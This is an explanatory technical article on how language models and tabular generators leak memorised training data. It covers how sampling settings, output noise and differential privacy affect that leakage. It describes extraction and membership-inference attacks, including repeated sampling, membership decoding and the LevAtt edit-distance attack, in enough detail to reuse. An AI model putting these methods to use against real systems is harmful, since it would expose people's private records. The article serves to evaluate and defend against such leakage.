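# Reducing the leakage of memorised training data by perturbing outputs and altering token probabilities during sampling

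## How generative models repeat training data and how a defence is measured

A generative model learns the patterns in a large collection of text, tables or images and produces new material of the same kind, but some of its output repeats the training data. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed this in an early study, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, using GPT-2, OpenAI's language model trained on 40 GB of web text. They generated a large pool of samples, ranked them by how unexpectedly probable they were, and checked 1,800 of the top candidates against the training data with OpenAI's help. More than 600 were word-for-word copies. One recovered text contained a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

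Table rows and images can leak in the same way, and so can private records that a user includes in a prompt as examples. One family of defences changes the model's output without changing the trained model. The operator can add noise to finished records (output perturbation) or change the probabilities from which the model draws each piece of text (sampling-time intervention).

### From logits to text

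A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or digits. Its vocabulary is fixed (Llama 1, a model from Meta, has 32,000 tokens). Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $u$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 by default. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

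Suppose a model is generating a row of a medical table and has reached "17.", with only four possible next tokens. The training data contained a record of a patient whose value was 17.5.

| Next token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 0.5 | Top-k (k = 2) | Top-p (p = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 65.7% | 47.4% | 86.7% | 73.1% | 66.5% |
| 6 | 3 | 24.2% | 28.7% | 11.7% | 26.9% | 24.5% |
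| 4 | 2 | 8.9% | 17.4% | 1.6% | 0 | 9.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0.03% | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns use a temperature of 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution and a lower one sharpens it. People usually pick the value by trial and error for each application, according to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. With k = 1, it always picks the most probable token, which is greedy decoding.

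Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced it because the number of reasonable continuations can range from one to hundreds, so no single k suits every context. The size of the top-p set depends on the shape of the distribution, and so also on the temperature. The widely used vLLM software applies temperature first, then top-k, then top-p, and then samples a token, as *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) documents. In the example, p = 0.95 keeps three tokens at T = 1, all four at T = 2 and only two at T = 0.5.

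Small changes in a token's probability at each step compound over many steps. If a memorised value ran to ten digits and the correct digit had the probabilities in the top row at each step, the model would produce the whole string about 1.5% of the time at T = 1, 0.06% at T = 2 and 24% at T = 0.5. Sampling-time defences rely on this effect. But probability taken from the memorised token goes to other tokens, and Holtzman and colleagues showed that text becomes incoherent when too much of it ends up in the tail. Each of the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens there has a tiny probability, but together they are sampled often enough to disrupt the text.

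### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

Memorisation is a model's capacity to reproduce particular training examples rather than only their general patterns. Ordinary training encourages memorisation because it adjusts the model to raise the probability of each next token in the training text, and a model that had stored every continuation would score perfectly. Extraction is the recovery of training data from the model's outputs. It is verbatim if the copy is exact and near-verbatim if a few characters or tokens differ.

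The usual test, called discoverable extraction, splits a training passage in two, gives the model the first part and checks whether greedy decoding returns the second part exactly. It takes little compute but misses a good deal of memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Given the start of a passage, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 1 produced a greedy continuation that differed slightly from the book, so the usual test recorded no extraction. Under top-k sampling with k = 40, however, the exact passage had a probability of 0.143, or about one in seven. Including two near-verbatim versions raised the total to 0.358. A defence that changes one word in a copied paragraph would pass the exact-match test even though the output would still be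 a near-verbatim copy.

The opposite error is to count every match with the training data as memorised, because some text is simply predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by running the same test on Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and on matched passages written after its training ended. With endings ten tokens long, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was no evidence of memorisation. With endings of 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, which makes a long match much better evidence than a short one. If an experiment finds fewer short matches after a defence is applied, part of the drop may be due to the text becoming less predictable.

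The same paper distinguishes what a model has memorised from what anyone could extract from it. In its matched comparison, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but passages covering only 12.3% of the book would almost certainly appear verbatim within 100,000 queries, which the paper takes as a realistic limit on repeated attempts. Defences that act on the output can lower only the second figure, because they do not change the model's weights.

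Membership inference is a less demanding task than extraction, since the attacker only has to determine whether a given record belonged to the training data, or to the private examples in the prompt. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game. One party trains a model, flips a coin, and hands the attacker either a record from the training set or a fresh record from the same source, and the attacker has to tell which it is. In practice, an attack computes a score for the record and answers "member" if the score exceeds a threshold. A correct answer can itself do harm, for example when the dataset is a clinic's patient list. Membership inference is also the usual way to audit a defence because, as *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) explains, protection against it also protects against stronger attacks,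 such as reconstructing the record.

### Who the attacker is

The weakest attacker has only the released data. Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this the no-box setting in *When Tables Leak*. The attacker can download a published synthetic table but knows nothing about the model behind it and cannot query it. The attacker can still attempt membership inference by measuring the distance between a real record and the nearest synthetic row. Extraction in this setting means finding copied material in the released data.

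An attacker who can query the model chooses the prompts and can repeat them, which makes extraction far easier. *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data* (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of controlling the input in a simple case, linear regression with noise added for privacy. If the attacker picks the input, a single synthetic data point can leak as much in the worst case as publishing the whole model. If the inputs are random and stay hidden, releasing a small number of points leaks less than publishing the model. The result does not carry over directly to large language models, but it is a good reason to be careful about defences tested only against the no-box attacker.

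A still stronger attacker sees the logits or the probabilities. Carlini and colleagues had this access in the GPT-2 study, where they could compute the probability of any sequence but could not inspect the weights. Such an attacker does not need to wait for the model to generate a rare passage, because one pass through the model gives the passage's exact probability, however small. An unusually high probability suggests that the passage was in the training data. A sampling-time defence against this attacker has to alter the probabilities that the interface returns as well as the token that it draws. An attacker who has the weights can run the model without the defence.

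### Where a defence can act

There are four places to intervene. The first is the data, from which a developer can remove duplicates or sensitive records before training. In the GPT-2 study, Carlini and colleagues recommended carefully removing duplicates but warned that this cannot prevent all attacks.

The second is training, where the standard private method, DP-SGD, limits how far any one example can move the model at each step and then adds random noise to the combined update. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to DP-fy Your Data* why this needs so much computation. The software must compute a separate update for every example, which is the slowest part, and getting a useful model takes much larger batches and a lot of tuning.

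The remaining places to intervene are sampling and the finished output. Defences there are practical for a hospital that uses somebody else's model, since it cannot clean the model's training data and may have neither the computing power nor the permission to retrain. Ward and colleagues tested a defence of each kind on synthetic tables. One reshapes the logits during generation, so the operator needs access to them, which usually means using a model with open weights. The other changes digits in finished records and needs only the records, so it is the only one of the two available to a customer who receives only text from a commercial service.

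Ponomareva and colleagues call protection at the point of prediction the weakest of the formal options, because it covers only the predictions and leaves the model itself unsafe to share. They add that it may in theory need much less noise. Pierquin and colleagues are more pessimistic about adding noise directly to the data that a non-private model generates, because the privacy loss grows with every record released, small changes can ruin an image, and they knew of no successful practical use. Their objection concerns noise with a formal guarantee, and noise without such a guarantee can still defeat particular attacks.

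In much of the privacy literature, including the paper by Pierquin and colleagues, "output perturbation" means adding noise to a model's learned parameters, because the parameters are the output of training. The sections that follow use the term instead for adding noise to what the model generates.

### Measuring leakage

A membership attack scores each sample and flags those above a threshold as members. The true-positive rate is the share of members it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The ROC curve plots one rate against the other for every threshold. The area under this curve, the AUC, equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. A good defence brings the AUC close to 0.5.

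An average of this kind can hide serious harm to a few people. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses about everyone else. Its AUC is barely above 0.5, yet those few people have lost their privacy completely. They also ran a simple real attack on an image classifier. Its 60% accuracy suggests a greater privacy risk, but it found no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026), for example, reports the share of members found while at most 1% of non-members are wrongly flagged, where guessing would find 1% of members. Ward and colleagues use false-positive rates of zero and 10%, and at 10% a true-positive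 rate of 0.10 is no better than chance.

An attack with a low false-positive rate can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) points out that members are usually a small part of the population. If 1,000 of 100,000 people are in the training data, an attack that finds 20% of members at a 1% false-positive rate flags 200 members and 990 non-members, so about five out of six people it flags are not in the training data. Laboratory tests mostly use equal numbers of members and non-members, which makes the same attack look far more reliable.

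### Measuring fidelity and utility

A model that output random digits would leak no training data but would be useless, so leakage should be reported together with a measure of how useful the output is. One such measure is fidelity, which is how closely the statistics of generated data match those of real data. Studies of tabular data often measure fidelity with two distances, and lower values mean a closer match.

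Maximum mean discrepancy starts from a similarity function $k$ that is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they grow apart. It compares the average similarity within the real data, within the synthetic data and between the two:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

where $x, x'$ are real records and $y, y'$ synthetic ones. If both sets come from the same distribution, the result is zero.

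The Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, values must move to turn one dataset into the other. If every value in a column shifts from 17.5 to 17.6, the distance is 0.1. Ponomareva and colleagues note that a small distance limits the error of any smooth statistical query, including queries nobody has planned yet. However, the distance depends on the scale of the data, and extreme values can dominate it. Over 315 runs with Llama 3.3 70B, Ward and colleagues recorded a mean Wasserstein distance of 1,369 with a standard deviation of about 22,000, while the discrepancy measure averaged 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.02. A few extreme runs probably account for most of the mean Wasserstein distance.

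Utility is how well the output serves its purpose. For tabular data, the common test is to train a predictor on synthetic data and test it on real data that was not used to train either the generator or the predictor. Researchers often report this result as an AUC too, but here higher is better, so a results table can contain one AUC that should be near 0.5 and another that should be near 1. Ponomareva and colleagues advise using a predictor similar to the one that will eventually use the data, because a model trained on data that looks faithful can still perform poorly.

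For text, a common measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity does not always mean better text. Holtzman and colleagues found that text chosen for high probability had a lower perplexity than human writing and fell into repetitive loops, while text from unrestricted sampling had a higher perplexity than human writing. They argue that generated text should match the perplexity of human text. Memorised passages also tend to have very low perplexity, so perplexity may rise somewhat after a defence simply because the model no longer reproduces them.

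### Differential privacy

The leakage measures describe attacks that somebody ran, and a better attack may come along. It has happened often: *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* notes that newer attacks broke many defences that had no formal proof. Differential privacy limits all attacks at once. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

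$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The procedure can be a training run, a generator of synthetic tables or, with suitable changes to the probabilities, a token sampler. The parameter $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, and a smaller value means stronger protection. The term $\delta$ allows a small failure of the strict bound, and practitioners usually set it below one divided by the number of records. When $\delta$ is zero, the guarantee is called $\varepsilon$-differential privacy.

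The definition limits how accurately an attacker can infer membership. Let $S$ be the set of outputs for which an attacker answers "member". Then the true-positive rate is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-positive rate, plus $\delta$. Ignoring $\delta$, an attacker who accepts a 1% false-positive rate can find at most 2.7% of members at $\varepsilon = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 10$ the multiplier is about 22,000, so this bound exceeds 100% and does not limit the attacker.

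The differential privacy blog *Ted is writing things* explains the same limit through betting odds. Seeing the output can multiply the attacker's odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a person is in the data can become at most 73% sure at $\varepsilon = 1$, and 99.995% sure at $\varepsilon = 10$. The same blog's *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?* shows that a suspicion of 10% can rise above 99% at $\varepsilon = 7$.

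Ponomareva and colleagues nonetheless call values of $\varepsilon$ below ten reasonable and values below one strong. The two views are less opposed than they look, because the bound covers an attacker who knows every other record and has unlimited computing power, and real attackers usually have much less. Nearly all the reassurance at $\varepsilon = 10$ therefore comes from the gap between that attacker and real ones, which only tests can measure, rather than from the theorem. Ponomareva and colleagues themselves recommend auditing with real attacks.

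The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ covers single accounts, a person with two accounts has an effective $\varepsilon$ of 2. Privacy loss also adds up as the model generates text. Under the simplest accounting rule, a thousand tokens with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ each give a total of $\varepsilon = 10$. Tighter rules give a lower total, but a sampler that uses private data for every token still leads to more privacy loss over a page than over a sentence.

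## Experiments with ordinary sampling settings

Many deployed language models sample their tokens at random, so they do not reproduce a memorised passage every time. If that randomness protected training data well enough, an operator could defend a model just by choosing its temperature, top-k and top-p settings.

### How repeated attempts add up

The probability $p$ that one attempt reproduces a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the correct text before it. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

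$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A passage of 50 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each has a probability $p$ of about 0.61 of being generated in a single attempt. At 0.9 each, $p$ is only about 0.005, but the chance of generating the passage at least once in 1,000 attempts is still 99.4%. A defence that cut $p$ tenfold would lower that chance to 40%, and an attacker could restore it to 99.4% by making 10,000 attempts.

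In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) used this formula to measure memorisation. They count a passage as extractable if $n$ attempts reproduce it at least once with some chosen probability, such as 90%. They can calculate this without running the attempts, because one pass of the passage through the model gives the probability of every token, and any sampling setting can then be applied to those probabilities. To check the calculation, they generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages with Pythia 6.9B, an open model with public training data, and found that the success rates matched the formula.

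Greedy decoding can miss a passage that sampling produces, as with *The Great Gatsby*. Under greedy decoding, Pythia 12B placed a Japanese handball player at the 1984 Olympics instead of the 1988 Olympics, but top-k sampling with k = 40 produced the exact Wikipedia text about once in eleven attempts.

In their main experiment, Hayes and colleagues took 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of Pythia's training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each email and checked whether it produced the next 50. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the emails from Pythia 2.8B, while top-k sampling with k = 40 extracted 9.04% given enough attempts. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Luck explains little of this, because when extraction had to have at least a 90% chance of success within 500,000 attempts, the 2.8B model reproduced 4.4% of the Enron emails but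 only 0.3% of emails outside its training data. Those other emails came from a spam collection, so they are not a close match for office correspondence.

Randomness did help against attackers who made only a few attempts. With Pythia 2.8B, sampling took more than 17 attempts per email to extract as many emails as greedy decoding at a 50% chance of success, and more than 169 at a 99.9% chance. Limiting repeated queries would therefore add protection. Some memorised text is also unlikely to appear in any number of attempts an attacker could realistically make. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues found that a book passage can count as memorised even when the probability of generating it is close to $10^{-27}$. Even at $10^{-21}$, an attacker making a thousand queries per second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of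 seeing the passage.

### Changing the temperature, top-k and top-p

Hayes and colleagues repeated the Enron test on Pythia 2.8B with other sampling settings, and no setting was safest for every number of attempts. With a required success probability of 10%, top-k sampling with k = 2 extracted about 1.5% of the emails in a single attempt, more than with k = 40 or k = 80. With more attempts, however, the larger values of k leaked more. Top-p and temperature showed similar trends.

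The reversal happens because a small k has two opposite effects. It removes competing tokens, which raises the probability of those that remain and makes a strongly memorised passage more likely to appear. It also gives every token outside the top k a probability of zero, so a passage with even one such token can never appear. At k = 40, this made roughly 9,000 of the 10,000 emails impossible to generate.

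Suppose a passage has 49 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each and one with a probability of 0.01, which ranks 30th among the candidates for its position. With k = 10, the model can never produce the passage, but with k = 40, each attempt succeeds about 0.6% of the time, and 1,000 attempts will almost always produce it at least once. Lowering k therefore blocks passages like this one, but it makes the best-memorised passages easier to extract. Attackers can also exploit the settings if the interface lets users choose them. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) cites work in which tuning all three settings sometimes doubled the amount of data extracted.

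Raising the temperature reduces leakage more for long passages than for short ones. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) examines models that had seen a test's solutions during training. It uses an exponent $\alpha$ to describe how quickly a model becomes more certain as it works through a memorised solution. If $\alpha$ is above 1, the chance of reproducing the whole solution levels off above zero, however long the solution is. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the chance keeps falling with length. Sampling at temperature $T$ changes the exponent to roughly $\alpha/T$, so an exponent of 1.5 at $T = 1$ drops to about 0.75 at $T = 2$, and the model becomes unlikely to reproduce long solutions in full.

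A temperature high enough to disrupt memorised passages also damages ordinary text. Suppose a memorised token has a probability of 0.99 and a hundred other tokens share the remaining 1% equally. At $T = 2$ the memorised token falls to about 0.50, and 50 such tokens in a row become practically impossible. But an ordinary word that was just as certain also falls to 0.50, so about half of such words would come out wrong. If a single competing token holds the whole 1%, the memorised token falls only to 0.91. The full passage then has a probability of about 0.8% per attempt, and a few hundred attempts will probably produce it. The logit-reshaping defence for tables that Ward and colleagues tested resembles a temperature change, so it may have the same trade-off.

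### Passages that appear many times in the training data

Borec, Sadler and Schlangen (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of Nucleus Sampling on Mitigating Text Memorization*, tested top-p sampling on models whose training data they controlled. They took about 500,000 web texts and duplicated some so that 280 texts appeared twice, another 280 three times, and so on up to 30 times. They then trained two small GPT-Neo models further on this collection for one pass. They expected a larger p to let in tokens from outside the memorised text and break up the copying.

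| Model | Copies in the training data | Reproduced exactly at p = 0.2 | Reproduced exactly at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 15 | 10% | 4% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 20 | 69% | 37% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 25 | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-Neo 350M | 25 | 93% | 84% |

A larger p roughly halved copying of texts that appeared 15 or 20 times. At every setting, the models reproduced most of the texts that appeared 25 to 30 times, and even at p = 0.8 the amount of copying was close to that of greedy decoding.

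This happens because top-p sampling is designed to exclude unlikely tokens, and in a memorised passage those are the tokens that would make the output differ from the original. When one token's probability exceeds p, it is the only token allowed. Under unrestricted sampling, the passage with 50 tokens at 0.9 each had a 0.5% chance of being reproduced per attempt. With p = 0.8, every token in the passage exceeds the threshold, so the model reproduces it every time.

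Borec and colleagues did not vary the number of attempts, so their result that a larger p leaks less is compatible with the Enron result, in which a larger p leaked more after many attempts. Some of the outputs that their exact-match test counted as protected were lightly altered copies. For texts with 30 copies, the outputs that were not exact matches scored between 0.67 and 0.84 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences on which 1 means identical. For texts that appeared once, the score was at most 0.02.

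The rates probably do not apply to large commercial models. The tested models were small, and the researchers trained only the attention heads, which earlier work had found most prone to memorisation. They also stopped at p = 0.8, although Holtzman and colleagues proposed 0.9 and 0.95 for varied text. The arithmetic of the threshold still applies to models of any size.

### Near-verbatim copies

Computing the chance of a near-verbatim copy is much harder than computing the chance of an exact one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than $10^{12}$ sequences differ from a given 50-token passage in at most two positions. Reliably estimating a risk of 0.001 by sampling takes about 100,000 samples per passage. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper and colleagues get a useful figure with about as much computation as 20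 samples take.

Their method keeps 20 partial continuations. At each step it extends each one by each of the 40 tokens that top-k sampling would allow, computes the exact probability of each result, and keeps the 20 most probable. The last step keeps all the results, which gives up to 800 complete continuations. The method then discards those more than five token edits away from the training text (an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token) and adds up the probabilities of the rest. The model could produce all of these outputs, and the search may have missed others that are close enough to count, so the sum is a lower bound on the true risk.

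The search finds most of the relevant continuations because a probable continuation can rarely depart from the model's first choice of token. A 50-token continuation with a total probability of at least 0.001 must average at least about 0.87 per token, and can depart from the first choice at most nine times. For the *Great Gatsby* passage with a 0.143 chance of an exact copy, the chance of a near-verbatim copy is at least 0.716.

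On 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, greedy decoding reproduced 0.61% word for word. Counting every passage with at least a 0.001 chance of an exact copy raised the figure to 1.42%, and including near-verbatim copies raised it to 2.57%. Rates on articles written after training stayed near zero. With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, top-k sampling could not reproduce 1,289 passages word for word, but each still had at least a 0.001 chance of appearing as a near-verbatim copy. For one passage, a copy that differed only by a space after a dash had a probability of 0.777.

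### Recovering partly memorised text

An attacker who sees token probabilities can find memorised text more effectively than by sampling alone. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri (2026) first count how many tokens in a passage's ending the model fails to rank first, given the correct preceding text. Across seven kinds of training data, Pythia 6.9B ranked all of the last ten tokens first in 10.5% of passages and missed only one or two in a further 19%. They call all other passages without a perfect score, including that 19%, partly memorised, which is generous because a good model also ranks many tokens of unseen text first.

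Their attack, membership decoding, tries to correct the misses during generation. At each step it takes the 20 most probable tokens and compares the target model's probability for each with that of a small reference model, which has probably memorised less. It picks the token with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2\,p_{\text{target}}}{1.5\,p_{\text{reference}} + 0.5}$$

Suppose both models give a common word a probability of 0.5, while the token from the training text has a probability of 0.4 in the target model and 0.05 in the reference model. Greedy decoding picks the common word. Membership decoding picks the training token because its score is 1.39, compared with 0.80 for the common word.

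With one attempt per passage, the attack recovered between 5% and 9% of the ten-token endings with one miss, averaged over the seven kinds of data, and under 1% of those with two. Greedy decoding recovers none of these by definition. On Pythia 2.8B, the rate for one miss was still 6.0% with 50-token endings, where chance matches are much rarer. The attack also failed to recover about one in seven of the endings that greedy decoding gets right, so an attacker would want to run both.

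These rates are low, and the attack needs an interface that returns token probabilities. Chen and Shokri found that fewer passages can be recovered when the interface returns fewer probabilities.

### Judging a defence by one greedy output

A defence can pass the usual test, which generates one greedy output per prompt, while providing very little protection. For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.99 to each token of a memorised 50-token passage. If a defence lowers one of those probabilities to 0.45 and raises a different token to 0.50 at that position, greedy decoding picks the different token, and measured extraction falls from 100% to zero. Under sampling, the exact passage still appears in 27% of attempts, and the chance that it appears at least once in ten attempts is 96%.

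Testing only one greedy output can even rank two defences in the wrong order. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, compared methods that edit a model's weights to suppress 634 known passages in OLMo-7B. With one greedy output per passage, an older method called REVS looked better, with 12.62% of passages still recoverable against 14.51% for the new method. Checking 21 outputs per passage from greedy decoding, beam search and sampling raised the figures to 32.02% for REVS and 24.45% for the new method. Both methods edit weights, but the test would have the same flaw if used on a sampling-time defence.

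In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in unlearning, which is further training intended to make a model forget chosen material. They measured the expected leakage of the worst of $k$ sampled answers, which rose sharply with $k$ for almost every method they tried. In one example, three unlearned models were asked which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. Their greedy answers were irrelevant, but each model produced the correct number, 669, at least once in 64 samples, even at a temperature of 0.2.

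A comparison model, retrained without the material, also produced 669 at least once in 64 samples. Some matches occur by chance, as with short matches in Wikipedia passages, so a test with many samples needs such a control.

Average membership scores can miss verbatim copying, so they can't replace counting copies. *Leak It* (2026) tested whether repeated sampling helps an attacker tell training records from other records, compared with a classifier that reads the text without querying the model. The best sampling signal raised the AUC by 0.009, with a confidence interval that included zero. Sampling still reproduced a small group of training records word for word.

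## Experiments on tables: noise added after generation or during it

Ordinary sampling settings treat all tokens alike. In a table of numbers, records differ mostly in their digits, so researchers have tried adding noise there. Ward and colleagues (*Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, 2026) tested two ways of doing this. Their Digit Modifier changes digits in finished rows, and their Tendency-based Logit Processor changes the logits from which the model draws each token. They tested both against their own attack, LevAtt, which looks for copied strings of digits.

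### Rows as text

A table must be turned into text before a language model can learn from it. GReaT, an early method that fine-tunes GPT-2 (trains it further) on a table's rows, writes each cell as a short phrase. A row might become "age is 32, sex is female, income is >50k", an example from *DP-2Stage* (Afonja, Wang and colleagues, 2024). GReaT shuffles the columns during training so that the model doesn't depend on their order. The trained model then writes new sentences in the same form, and software converts them back into cells.

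The other approach, in-context generation, needs no training. The user puts real rows into the prompt as examples and asks for more like them. Ward and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini with the column names, summary statistics and up to 32 real rows at a time. A third model, TabPFN v2, was built for tables and generates one column at a time, each conditioned on the columns it has already filled.

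With either approach, a language model writes a number piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before. If the model has memorised 5213.7 and has just written "52", it is likely to continue with "13.7". Older neural generators such as CTGAN and TVAE produce all the values of a row at once, as numbers, so they have no strings of digits to memorise.

### The LevAtt attack

LevAtt measures how closely a real record matches any row in the released table, character by character. It uses the Levenshtein distance $\ell$, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. The attacker writes the record $x$ and every synthetic row in the same format, with the same number of decimals and the same separators, and computes

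$$\text{score}(x) = -\min_{s \in S}\ \ell(x, s)$$

where $S$ is the set of synthetic rows. A record whose nearest row is two edits away scores −2, and one whose nearest row is 15 edits away scores −15. The attacker flags the records with the highest scores as members. This takes nothing beyond the released table and the records to be tested.

Numerical distance can miss the same copies. Suppose a real record contains 5213.7 and two synthetic rows contain 9213.7 and 5198.2. The second is numerically much closer, differing by 15.5 rather than 4,000. But the first is one character edit away and the second is four, and a slightly corrupted copy would look like the first, with five of its six characters matching. Close matches are weaker evidence of copying in prose, because people often phrase the same thing in similar words, whereas long strings of digits rarely match by chance.

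The attack depends on formatting. If a generator writes a memorised 17.5 as 17.500, the edit distance rises although the value is the same, so an attacker has to convert the numbers to a common format first.

### Leakage from examples in a prompt

For in-context generation, Ward and colleagues reused the benchmark design from *Risk In Context* (Byun, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same UCLA group that used 35 public tables. In each run, a model received 32, 64 or 128 rows from one table as examples and generated the same number of synthetic rows. Repeating each setting with three random seeds gave 315 runs per model.

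| Model | Mean AUC, all runs | Members found at 10% false positives, all runs | Mean AUC, 20 leakiest runs | Members found at zero false positives, 20 leakiest runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 28% | 0.97 | 64% |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.58 | 19% | 0.97 | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.54 | 13% | 0.60 | 1% |

The averages are modest, but the worst runs leaked severely. On a table of baseball statistics, with 128 examples in the prompt, LevAtt separated members from non-members perfectly when the generator was TabPFN v2, while attacks based on numerical distance and density failed. A data holder who audited that release with the usual attacks would have judged it safe. The figure of 0.60 for GPT-4o mini is much weaker evidence of leakage, because a third of the runs had only 32 members to classify, and picking the best 20 of 315 runs of that size would give an average near 0.60 by luck.

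Leakage was greater when the prompt held fewer examples. LevAtt's mean AUC against Llama fell from 0.67 with 32 rows to 0.60 with 128. Byun and colleagues found the same trend in the highest AUC among 13 attacks, which fell from 0.713 to 0.625. The highest of 13 noisy scores will usually be above 0.5 even if nothing leaks, so this measure overstates leakage. The trend is a problem for users, who turn to in-context generation mainly when they have little data.

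Ward and colleagues also conclude that leakage grows with model size, but three models are weak evidence for that. TabPFN v2 leaked more than GPT-4o mini, even though they describe TabPFN v2 as light enough to run on a single graphics processor and put GPT-4o mini at roughly 7 billion parameters.

### Leakage from fine-tuned models

Fine-tuned generators leaked less on average. Ward and colleagues trained several on five tables and released as many synthetic rows as there were training rows. The ranges below cover the tables on which each model trained successfully. The last two columns are averages over tables, and the discrepancy is the maximum mean discrepancy between real and synthetic data.

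| Generator | LevAtt AUC | Members found at 10% false positives | Discrepancy | AUC of a predictor trained on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealTabFormer (GPT-2) | 0.59–0.70 | 17–35% | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.51–0.64 | 10–27% | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.51–0.58 | 9–21% | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.50–0.58 | 10–13% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| GReaT (GPT-2) | 0.50–0.58 | 9–12% | 0.01 | 0.83 |
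| TVAE | 0.48–0.51 | 8–10% | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| CTGAN | 0.48–0.50 | 6–10% | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| DP-2Stage, ε = 10 | 0.48–0.53 | 8–11% | 0.04 | 0.50 |

RealTabFormer leaked the most, although its training includes a check meant to keep synthetic rows from lying too close to real ones. The check measures numerical distance, so it misses rows that copy digits from a real row but are numerically far from it. RealTabFormer's output was also the most useful for training a predictor. Across all runs, LevAtt's success had a correlation of 0.39 with the predictor's AUC, so more useful data tended to leak more, though the relationship was loose.

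Size did not predict leakage here either. Ward and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with Qwen, Llama and Mistral in RealTabFormer's training procedure, and all of them leaked less than the original. They suspect that the procedure's settings, which were tuned for GPT-2, did not suit the newer models well. A model that has learned a table poorly has probably also memorised less of it.

LevAtt detected no leakage in the output of CTGAN and TVAE, but this does not show that they are private, because the attack tests for a fault that they cannot have. In the benchmark by Byun and colleagues, with at most 128 training rows, the strongest of the 13 attacks reached a mean AUC between 0.58 and 0.63 against CTGAN, TVAE and a third neural generator.

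### Larger releases and longer rows

Releasing more generated rows gives a memorised row more chances to appear. Ward and colleagues used RealTabFormer to generate tables ranging from a quarter of the size of the training data to ten times its size, and LevAtt's AUC rose with every increase. On a table of faults in steel plates, going from the same size as the training data to ten times that size raised the AUC by as much as 20 percentage points.

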